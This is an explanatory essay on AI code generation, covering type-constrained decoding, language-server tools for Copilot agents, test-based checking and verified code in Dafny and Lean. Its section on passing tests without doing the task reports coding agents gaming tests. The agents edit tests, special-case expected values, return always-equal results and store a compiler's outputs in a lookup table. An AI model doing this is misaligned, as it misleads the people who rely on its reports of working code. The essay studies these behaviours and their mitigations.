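The check sometimes improved the program. When DeepSeek Coder 33B had to write a function that finds a number's largest divisor, it wrote a loop that returns the first one it finds. For some inputs, such as negative numbers, the loop finds nothing and the function returns no value, which its declared type doesn't allow. The check prevented the function from ending there, so the model added `return 1`.

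Type checks made generation take 39 percent longer on HumanEval and 52 percent longer on MBPP. Mündler and colleagues expect that implementing the checks in a faster programming language than Python would reduce this overhead.

### A larger test with the opposite result

In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (June 2026), Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues tested the same checker with the same six models. They generated about 104,000 programs, with ten runs at each of three temperatures. All six models did the HumanEval tasks, and the weakest and the strongest also did MBPP. Each program had a limit of 300 seconds or 1,000 tokens.

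The models solved more tasks without the checker in all 24 combinations of model, benchmark and temperature, and the difference was statistically significant in all but two. These are the results for HumanEval at a temperature of 0.1:

| Model | Correct, unchecked | Correct, checked | Compiles, unchecked | Compiles, checked | Over the limit, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.7% | 32.0% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 6.4% |
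| Gemma 2 9B | 58.4% | 50.5% | 92.6% | 92.7% | 7.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 67.6% | 98.3% | 94.6% | 4.8% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 50.3% | 46.5% | 92.6% | 94.9% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 74.8% | 68.0% | 98.3% | 95.6% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.3% | 72.3% | 98.1% | 90.9% | 3.5% |

Qwen2.5 32B's programs compiled less often with the type checker than without it. The checker helped weaker models write code that compiles, especially at high temperatures, where they make more mistakes. At a temperature of 1, CodeLlama's programs compiled 92.0 percent of the time with the checker and 85.5 percent without it, but CodeLlama solved slightly fewer tasks with the checker.

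With the checker, some programs ran out of tokens or time and counted as failures, which almost never happened without it. These failures explain at most about a third of Qwen's ten-point loss. Biagiola and colleagues also mention that the checker sometimes crashed, and some programs finished and compiled but did the wrong thing.

### From isPalindrome to isNaN

One HumanEval task asks for the number of even and odd palindromes up to n. (A palindrome is a number, such as 121, that reads the same in both directions.) Gemma 2 2B, working without the checker, wrote a main function that calls a helper and put the helper below it. In outline:

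```typescript
function countPalindromes(n: number): [number, number] {
    // for each i from 1 to n:
    //     if (isPalindrome(i) && i % 2 === 0) ...
}
function isPalindrome(num: number): boolean { ... }
```

TypeScript allows a function to call another that is defined later in the file, but Mündler and colleagues' checker doesn't support this. In one example, the model starts to call `isPalindrome` before defining it. The checker accepts `is`, because some built-in names begin that way, but blocks the rest of the name. The model continues with `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is "not a number". Later it tries to put the palindrome test in a helper called `isN`, but nothing calls that helper, so the program is well-typed but wrong. In other cases, the same block causes the model to repeat itself until it reaches the generation limit.

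The checker is sound here but incomplete, and it lacks a common feature. Biagiola and colleagues tested it on 4,231 programs that Gemma 2 2B had written without the checker and that the TypeScript compiler accepted. It rejected 982 of them, or 23 percent.

To measure how far the checker pushed models away from their usual code, they calculated each program's average negative log-likelihood:

−(1/n) Σᵢ log P(mᵢ | m₁ … mᵢ₋₁).

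Here n is the number of tokens in the program, and a higher value means the program is less likely under the model. At a temperature of 0.1, the checked programs were significantly less likely than the unchecked ones on 22 percent of tasks, averaged over the models and benchmarks. For Gemma 2 2B on MBPP, the figure was 32.8 percent. Programs that ran out of tokens or time were the least likely. On tasks that a model solved both with and without the checker, the likelihoods hardly differed.

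### Blocking a name after it has begun

A complete checker can also lead a model to the wrong method. In real Java, the list after `acct.` includes inherited methods such as `getClass`, so a monitor has to allow `get`. If the model then generates `Balance` next, the monitor blocks it, and the model may end up with `getClass`, which it would hardly ever have chosen without the monitor.

*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from PyTorch. The programmer wants to calculate the rank of a matrix, but version 2.0 of the library has moved the function from `torch.matrix_rank` to `torch.linalg.matrix_rank`. The model gives the old name a probability of 57 percent, the new one 19 percent, and `matrix_power`, which does a different calculation, only 0.2 percent. The checker allows `matrix_`, because `matrix_power` is a valid name, and then blocks `rank`. The model has to continue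 from `matrix_`, so it writes `power`. The check therefore raises the probability of `matrix_power` from 0.2 to 58 percent.

Ideally, blocking invalid programs would leave the relative chances of the valid ones unchanged. If one valid program was twice as likely as another, it should stay twice as likely. Blocking token by token changes these proportions. Write Zᵢ for the total probability of the tokens that the checker allows at step i. A valid program s then has the probability

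P(s with blocking) = P(s) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_N).

A program gains probability whenever the checker blocks its likely alternatives. Suppose a model writes five random bits, and the rules allow only 00000 and the 16 strings that begin with 1. Each of these 17 strings should have a probability of about 6 percent. But both 0 and 1 are allowed at the first step, so half of the attempts begin with 0. The checker then forces the other four bits to be 0. This raises the probability of each of those zeros from ½ to 1, and the probability of 00000 from 1/32 to 50 percent.

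Li and colleagues correct this by letting the decoder go back. When the checker blocks `rank`, AdapTrack recalculates how likely `matrix` should have been and gets about 0.55 percent instead of 60 percent. It then usually deletes `matrix_` and tries another beginning, such as `linalg`.

The AdapTrack test used 1,000 Python files from GitHub that use functions TensorFlow had moved in the same way. Qwen2.5 Coder 7B wrote the right name in 21.7 percent of the files without a checker, 35.6 percent with ordinary blocking and 49.3 percent with AdapTrack. The files were chosen because the functions had moved, so the gain would be smaller in everyday code. AdapTrack can't solve the `isPalindrome` problem, since a checker that rejects a valid name will also reject it on the second try.

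### Retraining the model or completing the checker

If a model and a checker disagree about which programs are acceptable, one can change either of them. Biagiola and colleagues first changed the model. They selected the tasks on which fewer than 10 percent of a model's programs passed the checker, and trained Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 32B further on these. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the checker and 0 if it didn't. The results at a temperature of 0.1 were:

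| Model and benchmark | Correct with checker, before → after | Correct without checker, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, HumanEval | 32.0% → 32.1% | 35.7% → 32.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | 44.9% → 46.6% | 50.4% → 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, HumanEval | 72.3% → 77.6% | 82.3% → 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, MBPP | 70.1% → 76.3% | 79.5% → 80.1% |

After retraining, far fewer programs ran out of tokens or time, and Qwen recovered about half of what it had lost. Gemma's gap on HumanEval closed mainly because the model became worse without the checker. This probably happened because the reward didn't depend on whether a program was correct. The retrained models never did significantly better with the checker than without it. The test included the tasks used for training, so the gains may be smaller on new tasks.

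To study a complete checker, Biagiola and colleagues turned to TOML, a simple format for settings files with lines such as `port = 8080`. Its grammar is small enough to implement fully. They asked three models to write 100 TOML documents from descriptions and counted those that matched the expected document exactly. Then they removed one feature at a time from the checker:

| Checker | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B |
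|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 40.3% | 62.5% |
| Complete grammar | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No comments allowed | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No dotted names allowed | 48.8% | 41.3% | 63.0% |
| No optional spaces allowed | 33.9% | 29.2% | 15.7% |
| No space allowed before `=` | 28.6% | 39.7% | 1.9% |

The complete checker raised the small model's score by 54 percent and Qwen2.5's by 2.5 percent. It made no difference to the largest model, which rarely made a grammar mistake. Forbidding a space before the equals sign, which doesn't affect a document's meaning, cut the largest model's score by 97 percent, and most of its documents ran out of time.

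The damage from a gap in a checker depends more on how often models write the unsupported syntax than on how much of the language is unsupported. Banning comments removed a whole language feature but was harmless, because the models rarely needed comments for these tasks. Banning a single space character did more harm, because models are used to writing it on almost every line.

### Why the two studies disagree

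The two TypeScript studies used the same checker. Without it, Qwen2.5 32B performed similarly in both, solving 79.6 percent of the HumanEval tasks in Mündler and colleagues' test and 82.3 percent in Biagiola and colleagues'. The studies differ mainly in when they switched the checker on.

Mündler and colleagues' checker covered only part of TypeScript. To estimate what a checker for the whole language could achieve, they let the model write each program freely, kept the programs that compiled, and had the model rewrite the others with the checker on. The checker therefore couldn't reject a program that had already compiled, such as one that calls `isPalindrome` before defining it. Replacing a program that didn't compile couldn't lower the score, because such a program can't pass any tests.

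Biagiola and colleagues ran the checker on every program, including the large majority that would have compiled without it. When the model was strong, the checker had few errors to prevent but could still interfere with many valid programs.

Mündler and colleagues' figures are good evidence that a constrained second attempt can rescue programs that failed to compile. For Qwen2.5 32B, 15 of the 21 programs rescued this way were also correct. The figures are weak evidence for running this checker all the time, and they don't include second attempts without the checker, which would have rescued some of the programs too.

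A third test supports this reading, though less clearly. Li and colleagues ran a version of the same checker, with several bugs fixed, on every program that four models of about 7 billion parameters wrote. With one attempt per task and greedy decoding, the checker lowered the score in five of eight comparisons and raised it in three. DeepSeek Coder gained the most, rising from 36 to 60 percent on MBPP. Li and colleagues attribute the losses to gaps in the checker, since a complete checker should accept a correct program that the model would have written anyway. AdapTrack scored higher than ordinary blocking in all eight comparisons, but in two of them the model scored higher still with no checker.

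When an editor or agent can run the real compiler, it makes sense to let the model write freely, compile the result, and try again with a partial checker only if compilation fails. Only the programs that fail then take the extra time of a second attempt.

### A guarantee that depends on finishing

Constrained decoding with a sound type checker guarantees that any program the model finishes is well-typed. A valid next token is always available, because the text so far can always be completed and the vocabulary includes every common character. But the model may keep choosing valid tokens without ever finishing the program.

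When a type checker blocks an invalid method name during generation, the model can get stuck in a loop of valid calls. This happened to CodeLlama 34B in one of Mündler and colleagues' tasks. It tried to call `.sort` on a number, which has no such method. The checker blocked the name, and the model wrote `.toString` instead. It then added `.slice`, `.concat`, `.split`, `.reverse` and `.join`, converting text to lists and back until it reached the output limit. Every step was well-typed, but the unfinished program didn't compile. Such loops caused a considerable share of the compile errors that remained in their study.

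The guarantee also depends on how well the checker is written. In Biagiola and colleagues' test, 0.69 percent of the checked programs were still invalid, not counting those that ran out of tokens or time. An editor that must guarantee that code compiles should therefore run the real compiler on the finished code, even if a checker has approved every token.

A language designed for the purpose allows a stronger guarantee. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (Li, Rahili and Zhao, 2025) describes sLua, a simplified version of Lua in which types come first, so the checker has little to infer. The researchers, who work at Netflix, wanted a model to invent new game mechanics while a video game is running, with no programmer to fix mistakes. Their checker blocks invalid programs and still allows every valid one. They also restricted the language and the functions that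 a program may call, which guarantees that the program stops and doesn't crash when it runs. But few programmers could do their daily work in such a small language.

*ChopChop* (2025) describes a general framework meant to make checkers easier to build. A developer defines a rule, and the tool works out whether any completion of the text can satisfy it. In tests that included type safety, the framework's output satisfied such rules more often than output from an unconstrained model or one with only a grammar check.

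Constrained decoding also requires access to the model's probabilities at each step. Mündler and colleagues noted in 2025 that commercial services returned only the chosen tokens, so outside developers couldn't add a type checker to them. The providers could add one themselves, just as some had already constrained output to valid JSON. But as their models improve, fewer TypeScript programs fail to compile, so they have less reason to add one for that language. Type checking may be more useful for rare languages. Mündler and colleagues cite tests in which 40 to 60 percent of the OCaml and Haskell programs written by leading models of the time failed to compile.

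### Writing the type derivation with the code

A checker that blocks tokens doesn't teach the model anything about types. *TyFLow* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2025) proposed training a model on a type checker's reasoning. When a type checker accepts a program, it can produce a type derivation, a proof that applies the language's typing rules step by step. The derivation for `int n = acct.balance()` uses a rule for method calls, the declared type of `acct`, and the fact that `balance` returns an `int`.

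Huang and colleagues noticed that the program can be reconstructed from the rules and names used in such a proof. They therefore trained models to produce a sequence of decisions about which rules and names to use, instead of ordinary text. To fill the gap in `int n = …`, for example, such a model would start with the goal "an expression of type `int`". It might choose the rule for method calls, which creates smaller goals for the object and the method. `balance` fits the method goal, but `deposit` doesn't because it returns nothing. At each step, the model receives the current goal and the relevant names and types, so it doesn't have to find them in a long file. When no goals are left, the system converts the decisions into code.

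Huang and colleagues proved that, for whatever typing rules the method contains, every program it produces is well-typed (soundness) and it can produce every well-typed program (completeness). It could therefore generate a call to a function defined later, provided that the rules allow it.

They tested two small models, with 220 million and 2 billion parameters, on a subset of Java and on SuFu, a research language with little training data. Both versions of each model had extra training on the task. "Correct" refers to the model's top answer:

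| Language and model size | Compile errors, text → decisions | Correct, text → decisions |
|---|---|---|
| SuFu, 220 million | 83.1% → 0% | 24.1% → 37.9% |
| SuFu, 2 billion | 61.2% → 0% | 29.3% → 43.1% |
| Java, 220 million | 38.5% → 3.5% | 10.5% → 11.9% |
| Java, 2 billion | 15.2% → 3.1% | 17.9% → 23.2% |

The remaining Java errors came from rules outside the implemented type system, such as the ban on code that can never run.

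Writing the derivation separately from the code worked much less well. Whether the smaller model wrote the derivation before or after the code, more than half of its SuFu programs still failed to compile. The model could also write a derivation that didn't match its code. Huang and colleagues' method prevents this mismatch by producing the code from the derivation.

Huang and colleagues also compared their method with rejection sampling, which generates whole programs and discards those that don't compile. On SuFu, rejection sampling raised the smaller model's share of correct answers from 24.1 to 31.0 percent, about half the gain from their method. On Java it made no difference. Rejection sampling isn't equivalent to constrained decoding, although they treat it as such. In the five-bit example, discarding whole strings would leave all 17 valid ones equally likely, while blocking bit by bit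 makes 00000 more likely than the others. So the comparison doesn't show how their method would perform against a token-by-token type checker.

The test sets were also small, with 58 tasks for SuFu and fewer than 70 for Java, so the smaller model's gain on Java amounts to about one task. Using the method for a full language would require writing down all its typing rules and retraining a model on the new format. The Java subset leaves out everyday features, including lambda expressions (short unnamed functions).

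## Copilot agents that query the symbol database

Unlike constrained decoding, a coding agent needs no access to the model's probabilities. It runs the compiler or language server as a separate program and reads its output. The agent works in a loop:

1. A control program sends the model the programmer's request and a list of available tools.
2. The model writes either a message to the programmer or a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its inputs.
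3. The control program runs the tool, which may search the code, edit a file, compile the project or run its tests.
4. The control program adds the tool's output to the model's input and returns to step 2, until the model writes a final message or reaches a limit.

The model generates a tool call token by token, like any other text, so it may pick the wrong tool or never call the right one. But the tool's output comes from an ordinary program.

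Agents mostly find code with `grep`, which lists every line containing a given piece of text. In the bank's project, a search for `withdraw` finds the calls to `Account`'s method, but also comments that mention it and methods with the same name in other classes. IntelliSense matches each name to its declaration, so it can leave those out.

### IntelliSense as a set of tools

Akinci (2025), in *Perform wide-sweeping refactors using C++ code editing tools for GitHub Copilot*, announced in November that Copilot's agent in Visual Studio could now use IntelliSense for C++. The first version was a private preview. The public preview, which Microsoft's *C++ code editing tools for GitHub Copilot* (2025) announced in December, had four tools:

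| Tool | What it returns for `withdraw` or `Account` |
|---|---|
| `get_symbol_info` | the type, declaration and scope of `withdraw` |
| `get_symbol_references` | every place that uses `withdraw` |
| `get_symbol_class_hierarchy` | the classes that `Account` inherits from, and those that inherit from it |
| `get_symbol_call_hierarchy` | the functions that call `withdraw`, and those it calls |

In February, Microsoft extended the idea to other languages. *Unlock language-specific rich symbol context using new find_symbol tool* (Microsoft, 2026) lists C++, C#, Razor and TypeScript, plus any language for which the programmer has installed a language server. The same month, *C++ symbol context and CMake build configuration awareness for GitHub Copilot* (Akinci, 2026) introduced C++ tools for VS Code. These tools also let the agent build and test a project with the configuration the programmer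 has selected in the editor.

A C++ language server for Copilot CLI, the version of Copilot that runs in a terminal, followed in April and became an installable plugin in June. GitHub says that without a language server, Copilot CLI may unpack a compiled Java library into a temporary folder and search the compiled files for clues about how to call a method.

The agent's tools depend on the same project settings as the programmer's completion list. According to Microsoft's *C++ Code Intelligence for GitHub Copilot CLI (Preview)* (2026), the C++ server needs a `compile_commands.json` file, which records how to compile each source file. Microsoft (2026) warns that the default program that creates it may leave things out or pick the wrong compiler. If the file omits `AUDIT`, the agent will get the same wrong answer about `freeze` as a programmer whose editor lacks that setting. In *New C++ language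 server config skill for Copilot CLI* (2026), GitHub tells programmers to repeat the set-up whenever the build configuration changes.

### Adding a parameter to withdraw

Microsoft's main example of a task for these tools is adding a parameter to a function and updating every call. Suppose the bank wants to record why money leaves an account:

```cpp
void withdraw(int amount, Reason reason);
```

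A `Reason` might be a customer's request, a fee or the correction of an error. The agent's work then divides like this:

| Step | What determines the result |
|---|---|
| Choose between the symbol tools and a text search | the model |
| List the uses of `Account::withdraw` | the language server |
| Choose a reason for each call | the model |
| Rewrite each call | the model writes the text, and an editing tool inserts it |
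| Compile the project | the compiler |
| Run the tests | the test program |
| Decide whether the task is finished | the model |

The list of uses is deterministic but may be incomplete. Microsoft's *Using C++ Development Tools with GitHub Copilot Chat* mentions a setting that limits how many references the tool returns, so a widely used function may have more calls than the agent receives. The list may also lack calls compiled only in the inspectors' program.

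The compiler can catch some of these omissions. After the change, an old call such as `acct.withdraw(50)` has too few arguments, so the compiler reports it. But the compiler checks only the configuration that the agent builds, and the model can accidentally disable this check by making the new parameter optional. If the default is `Reason::Customer`, every old call compiles, and a forgotten call that charges a monthly fee will record the fee as a customer's request.

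No analysis can supply the right reason for every call. In a function called `chargeMonthlyFee` the reason is obvious, but in one called `adjustBalance` it could be a fee or a correction. Either choice compiles, so the agent may need to ask the programmer.

The first step in the table is also uncertain. Microsoft's VS Code release notes, *February 2026 (version 1.110)* (2026), report that agents strongly tend to use `grep`, which the notes call "inferior for this scenario". Microsoft advises programmers to name the symbol tool in their request. It gives similar advice for Copilot CLI because some models call the C++ language server less often than others. However, GitHub's documentation states that Copilot CLI uses language servers automatically.

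### Using the editor's rename command

To rename `withdraw` to `takeOut` with a language server, a model only has to choose the new name and call the rename command. The server takes the old name's position and the new name, finds the references and produces all the edits by rule. VS Code's March update added a tool that lets agents do this.

*Multi-Agent Coordinated Rename Refactoring* (2026) describes a Java tool that divides the work in the same way. When a programmer renames an identifier, the model proposes matching names for related code, and the editor's own engine makes the changes. Twenty graduate students used the tool on their own projects for a week and accepted 91 percent of the proposed renames.

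GitHub's documentation says that a language server's rename "reliably updates every reference across the project". This applies only to what the server recognises as a reference. If `withdraw` is renamed, the old name remains in comments, settings files and any text the program uses to look up a method at run time. Programs outside the project that call `withdraw` will stop compiling.

The server also needs a complete index. In *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, Xu (2026) started Pyright, the Python analyser, and immediately requested all references to a function. Pyright returned one result, and waiting 40 seconds made no difference. After Xu opened all the source files, it returned 14. Another Python server found only five. A rename based on such a partial list would leave most calls unchanged.

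Many other edits have no ready-made command. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026) cites research in which existing engines did not support 61 of 100 types of refactoring (changes to a program's structure that should preserve its behaviour). A rule could fill in the new `withdraw` parameter with the same reason in every call, but it couldn't choose the right reason for each call.

### Language servers against text search

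Microsoft's December announcement supports the C++ tools with praise from an unnamed engineer but gives no measurements. Xu tested language-server access directly, with small sets of tasks from the Python library `requests`. Some agents could search only by text, and others could only look up definitions, references and file outlines. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.8:

| Task | Text search | Language server |
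|---|---|---|
| Name the files to change for 6 bug reports | 100% correct, 920 tokens | 100% correct, 971 tokens |
| List every call to 5 functions | precision 0.76, recall 0.67 | precision 1.00, recall 0.66 |
| Rename 6 functions across several files | 100% correct | 67% correct |

Bug reports often name the function at fault, so a text search finds it at once. The language server helped the agent avoid false calls but didn't help it find more of the real ones. The comparison favoured the language server, because Pyright supplied both the agent's information and the answers used to grade it.

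The agent had no rename command and had to edit each place itself, which helps explain why the result for renaming looks surprising for a task that references are meant to support. The server returned only file names and line numbers, so the agent read files about 15 times per rename to see the code. When Xu added the surrounding source lines to the server's results, the agent read files about three times per rename, and its success rate rose to 83 percent. The remaining failures apparently came from one comment that still contained the old name. Xu counted this as an error, although the program would run correctly.

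The language server helps more when names are less distinctive. In `hono`, a web framework written in TypeScript, only 7 percent of the `parseAccept` calls the agent found by text search were real, and the server greatly improved the list. For `decodeBase64`, every call found by text search was real, and the server added nothing. By the same logic, the bank would benefit most if several of its classes had a `withdraw` method.

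With the language server, the weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, used 26 percent fewer tokens to find files than without it, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 used more than twice as many. When agents could choose, they used the server for at most 6 percent of searches for files but for about half of searches for calls. These percentages are rough because there were so few tasks, all from small libraries.

Larger tests mostly measure whether the agent fixes a bug. *SWE-Master* (2026) gave agents language-server tools on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. MiniMax-M2.1's success rate rose from 68.4 to 70.4 percent and GLM-4.7's from 66.2 to 67.6 percent, with slightly fewer steps. These gains of ten and seven problems could be due to chance. *SWE-Master* also trained a smaller model to use the tools. Its success rate was 61.0 percent, down from 61.4 percent,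 but it read 23.7 percent fewer tokens, partly because the training changed its behaviour in other ways.

*How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (Bellam, 2026) reports a better-controlled experiment on related tools. It gave nine open models a search by meaning and a code graph, which records calls and inheritance much as Microsoft's hierarchy tools do. The models had to find the functions to change for 500 problems. In a placebo condition, the same tools returned random functions, to test whether merely having more tools affected the results.

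With the real tools, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters found all the right functions in 21.4 percent of attempts, up from 11.4 percent with text search alone. The 32-billion-parameter version rose only from 28.9 to 31.4 percent, a gain that narrowly missed Bellam's threshold for significance. The placebo did not help. Nearly all the gain came from the search by meaning, and for most models the code graph added nothing measurable. Larger models gained less because they often found the code without help.

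A code graph can help agents when text search has nothing to match. In *CodeCompass* (2026), a code graph raised agents' scores from 76.2 to 99.4 percent on tasks with hidden dependencies, but did not help where text search already worked. On a third group of tasks, about code structure, the agents never used it. In a 20-task pilot in *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026), agents also mostly ignored an optional call-graph tool.

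Extra tools can also raise costs. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, gave a code index to two agent programs, including Anthropic's Claude Code. The index had an inconsistent effect and, in the worst case, raised the cost per task by 28 percent. Short written instructions on avoiding waste cut costs by 8 to 42 percent.

The form of a tool can affect reliability even when the tool provides no new information. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026) compared six sets of tools with similar abilities in 11,700 runs. The share of problems solved hardly changed, but the weakest model's estimated chance of solving the same problem nine times in a row rose from 2.0 to 9.4 percent when it had separate tools for searching, viewing and editing instead of only a command line.

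For strong models, these results support giving agents a language server for specific jobs, such as finding every call to a method with a common name. They don't show that it helps much with ordinary bug fixes. Most of the evidence comes from Python, where references are hard to resolve, and none of these experiments tested Microsoft's C++ tools. Agents might benefit more in C++, because its declared types help the server resolve references and its macros make text search less reliable.

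### What a successful build and test run establish

After editing, the agent compiles the project and runs its tests. If either step fails, it reads the error and tries again. A successful build shows that, in the configuration built, every name the compiler checked exists and the types fit, and a passing test shows that the code gave the expected result for one chosen input.

Hu and colleagues found that agents reran the same test on unchanged code in 50 to 83 percent of tasks, which normally adds no evidence. The agents often did this because they lacked information about how to run a project's tests properly or had stopped making progress.

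Programmers expect more from a change than passing tests. METR (2026), an evaluation organisation, asked open-source maintainers to review changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how inconsistent maintainers' decisions are. According to The Decoder, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and couldn't revise their work in response to comments the way a human contributor would, so METR doesn't treat the result as a basic limit on what agents can do.

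OpenAI points out that many tests in these benchmarks came from one particular change to a project and may also reject a different but valid solution.

### Passing tests without doing the task

An agent that works until the tests pass may pass them without solving the problem. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures this by altering tests so that they contradict the task. In the bank example, the task might be to make `deposit` add the given amount, while a test requires that depositing 10 into an account with 50 leaves 61. A correct program must fail this test, so an agent can pass it only by changing the test or by writing code that breaks the instructions, such as a special case for that deposit.

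Zhong and colleagues told the agents to follow the task description, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. On problems from real projects, GPT-5 still passed 76 percent of the tasks in which one expected value was wrong and 54 percent of those in which two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9 percent.

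Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. Some OpenAI models returned results that counted as equal to anything, so every comparison succeeded. Others counted how often a test had called a function and changed the answer accordingly.

The instructions and the working environment had a large effect on these rates. For GPT-5, Zhong and colleagues report:

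| Change | Tasks | Share passed |
|---|---|---|
| Tell it to stop and explain faulty tests, instead of just to pass the tests | short problems | 92% → 1% |
| Add a command for stopping and calling a human | real projects | 54% → 9% |
| Hide the tests | real projects | near zero |

The command for calling a human had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Averaged over all models, allowing several submissions with feedback made matters worse by raising the share of impossible tasks passed from 33 to 38 percent, though it also raised the success rate on the ordinary versions from 80 to 83 percent.

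Most real tests don't contradict the task, so these figures don't show how often agents cheat in daily work. But unclear tasks seem to cause similar behaviour. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that three commercial agents gamed tests far more often on ambiguous problems than on clear ones, although only nine of its problems were ambiguous.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, studied agents building whole programs, from a small text parser to an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined the same features. A database program, for example, had visible tests for joining two tables and for grouping rows, and hidden tests that did both in one query. Zhao and colleagues measured the gap

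Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code running Opus 4.6 had average gaps of 43 to 48 percentage points. Weaker models tended to have larger gaps. The gap at the 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size, though size explained little of the variation.

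Deliberate exploits were rare. In the most striking case, OpenAI's coding agent Codex had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. This version passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version from the same run, a real compiler, had passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search procedure that managed the run selected the table because its visible score was higher.

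More often, the features worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping rows couldn't use columns from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden scores "reward hacking", a term for scoring well on a measure without achieving its purpose. But *Countdown-Code* (2026) notes that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of reward hacking. The database may be unfinished. Either way, its owner can't detect the failures from the visible tests.

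### Tests the agent cannot see or change

Making tests read-only prevents the agent from editing them, which was the main way Claude models passed impossible tasks. The agent can still read the expected results, so it can still write special cases or store answers. Hiding the tests prevents both, but in Zhong and colleagues' experiment it also reduced success on the ordinary tasks, probably because the agent lost useful feedback.

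Adding more visible tests narrows the gap less reliably. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap for the database fell from 35 to 9 percentage points, but the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points. The gap barely changed on several other tasks.

A team can get some of both benefits by splitting its tests. The agent works with read-only tests of each feature, and a separate system runs hidden tests on the finished code. For the bank, a visible test might withdraw 10 from an account with 50, while a hidden test withdraws money, charges a fee and checks both the balance and the recorded reasons. The agent should also have an approved way to report that a task or test is wrong, as agents had in the most successful version of Matter's experiment with missing packages.

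If the team returns each hidden-test failure to the agent and asks for another attempt, the agent gradually learns what those tests require and can start fitting its code to them. The team then needs new hidden tests for the final check.

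## Code generated with a machine-checked proof

Hidden tests still cover only some of the inputs a program may receive, but a proof can cover all of them. In the strongest form of this idea, a language model writes both the code and a proof that the code meets its specification, and a small program checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the model. The model may write something different on every run, but the checker always gives the same result for the same proof.

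George Necula described this arrangement in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), long before language models could write programs. Necula wanted a computer to run a stranger's program safely:

1. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, such as a ban on reading other programs' memory.
2. The computer reads the stranger's program and works out a formula that is true only if the program obeys the policy.
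3. The stranger supplies a proof of the formula.
4. The computer checks the proof and runs the program only if the proof is valid.

The untrusted code producer does the hard part, finding the proof. If someone alters the program in transit, the formula to be proved changes with it. Either the old proof does not prove the new formula, or it does and the altered program is also safe.

The same memory policy can apply to every program the computer receives, but before anyone can prove that `withdraw` is correct, someone has to specify what it should do.

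### A specification for withdraw

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. In Dafny, the bank could specify that a withdrawal lowers the balance by exactly `x` and never takes it below zero:

```dafny
class Account {
  var balance: int

  method withdraw(x: int)
    requires 0 <= x <= balance
    modifies this
    ensures balance == old(balance) - x
    ensures balance >= 0
}
```

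The `requires` line is a precondition, which the caller must guarantee. The `ensures` lines are postconditions, which the method must guarantee in return, and `old(balance)` is the balance before the call. Suppose a model writes this body:

```dafny
{
  if x < balance {
    balance := balance - x;
  }
}
```

The type checker accepts it, and it passes a test that withdraws 10 from a balance of 50. But if a customer withdraws all 50, the condition is false and the balance stays at 50.

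To find the mistake, the verifier follows each path through the body. Write b for the balance before the call and b′ for the balance after it. If x < b, then b′ = b − x, and both postconditions hold. Otherwise b′ = b, and the verifier looks for numbers that satisfy the precondition but break the first postcondition:

0 ≤ x ≤ b, x ≥ b and b ≠ b − x.

The body breaks a postcondition when b = 50 and x = 50, so Dafny rejects it. The correct body is `balance := balance - x;`. Its only path gives b′ = b − x, which is the first postcondition, and the second follows because x ≤ b. No numbers break either postcondition, so Dafny accepts the body for every balance and every permitted amount.

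Callers must satisfy the precondition. Code that might withdraw 80 from an account with 50 won't verify until it checks the balance first. If the request comes from unverified code, the program needs an ordinary run-time check.

### What one has to trust

Dafny sends its formulas to Z3, an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions. Verus does much the same for Rust programs. In both, the programmer often has to add hints, such as a condition that stays true on every pass through a loop. In Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, the proof is an explicit chain of logical steps. A person, a search program or a language model can find the steps, and a small kernel then checks each one.

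| Tool | To accept the proof, one trusts | To run the code, one also trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | the translation into formulas, and the solver | the compiler into Python, Rust or another language |
| Verus | the translation into formulas, and the solver | the Rust compiler |
| Lean | the kernel | Lean's compiler and runtime |

Lean is the closest to Necula's small checker. Dafny relies on an SMT solver, which is a large program, and if the solver wrongly reports that no counterexample exists, Dafny accepts a faulty method. More often the solver runs out of time, and Dafny rejects a method that may be correct. *VERINA* (2025) mentions a third route, in which the tool Aeneas translates Rust programs into Lean. The user then has to trust the translation too.

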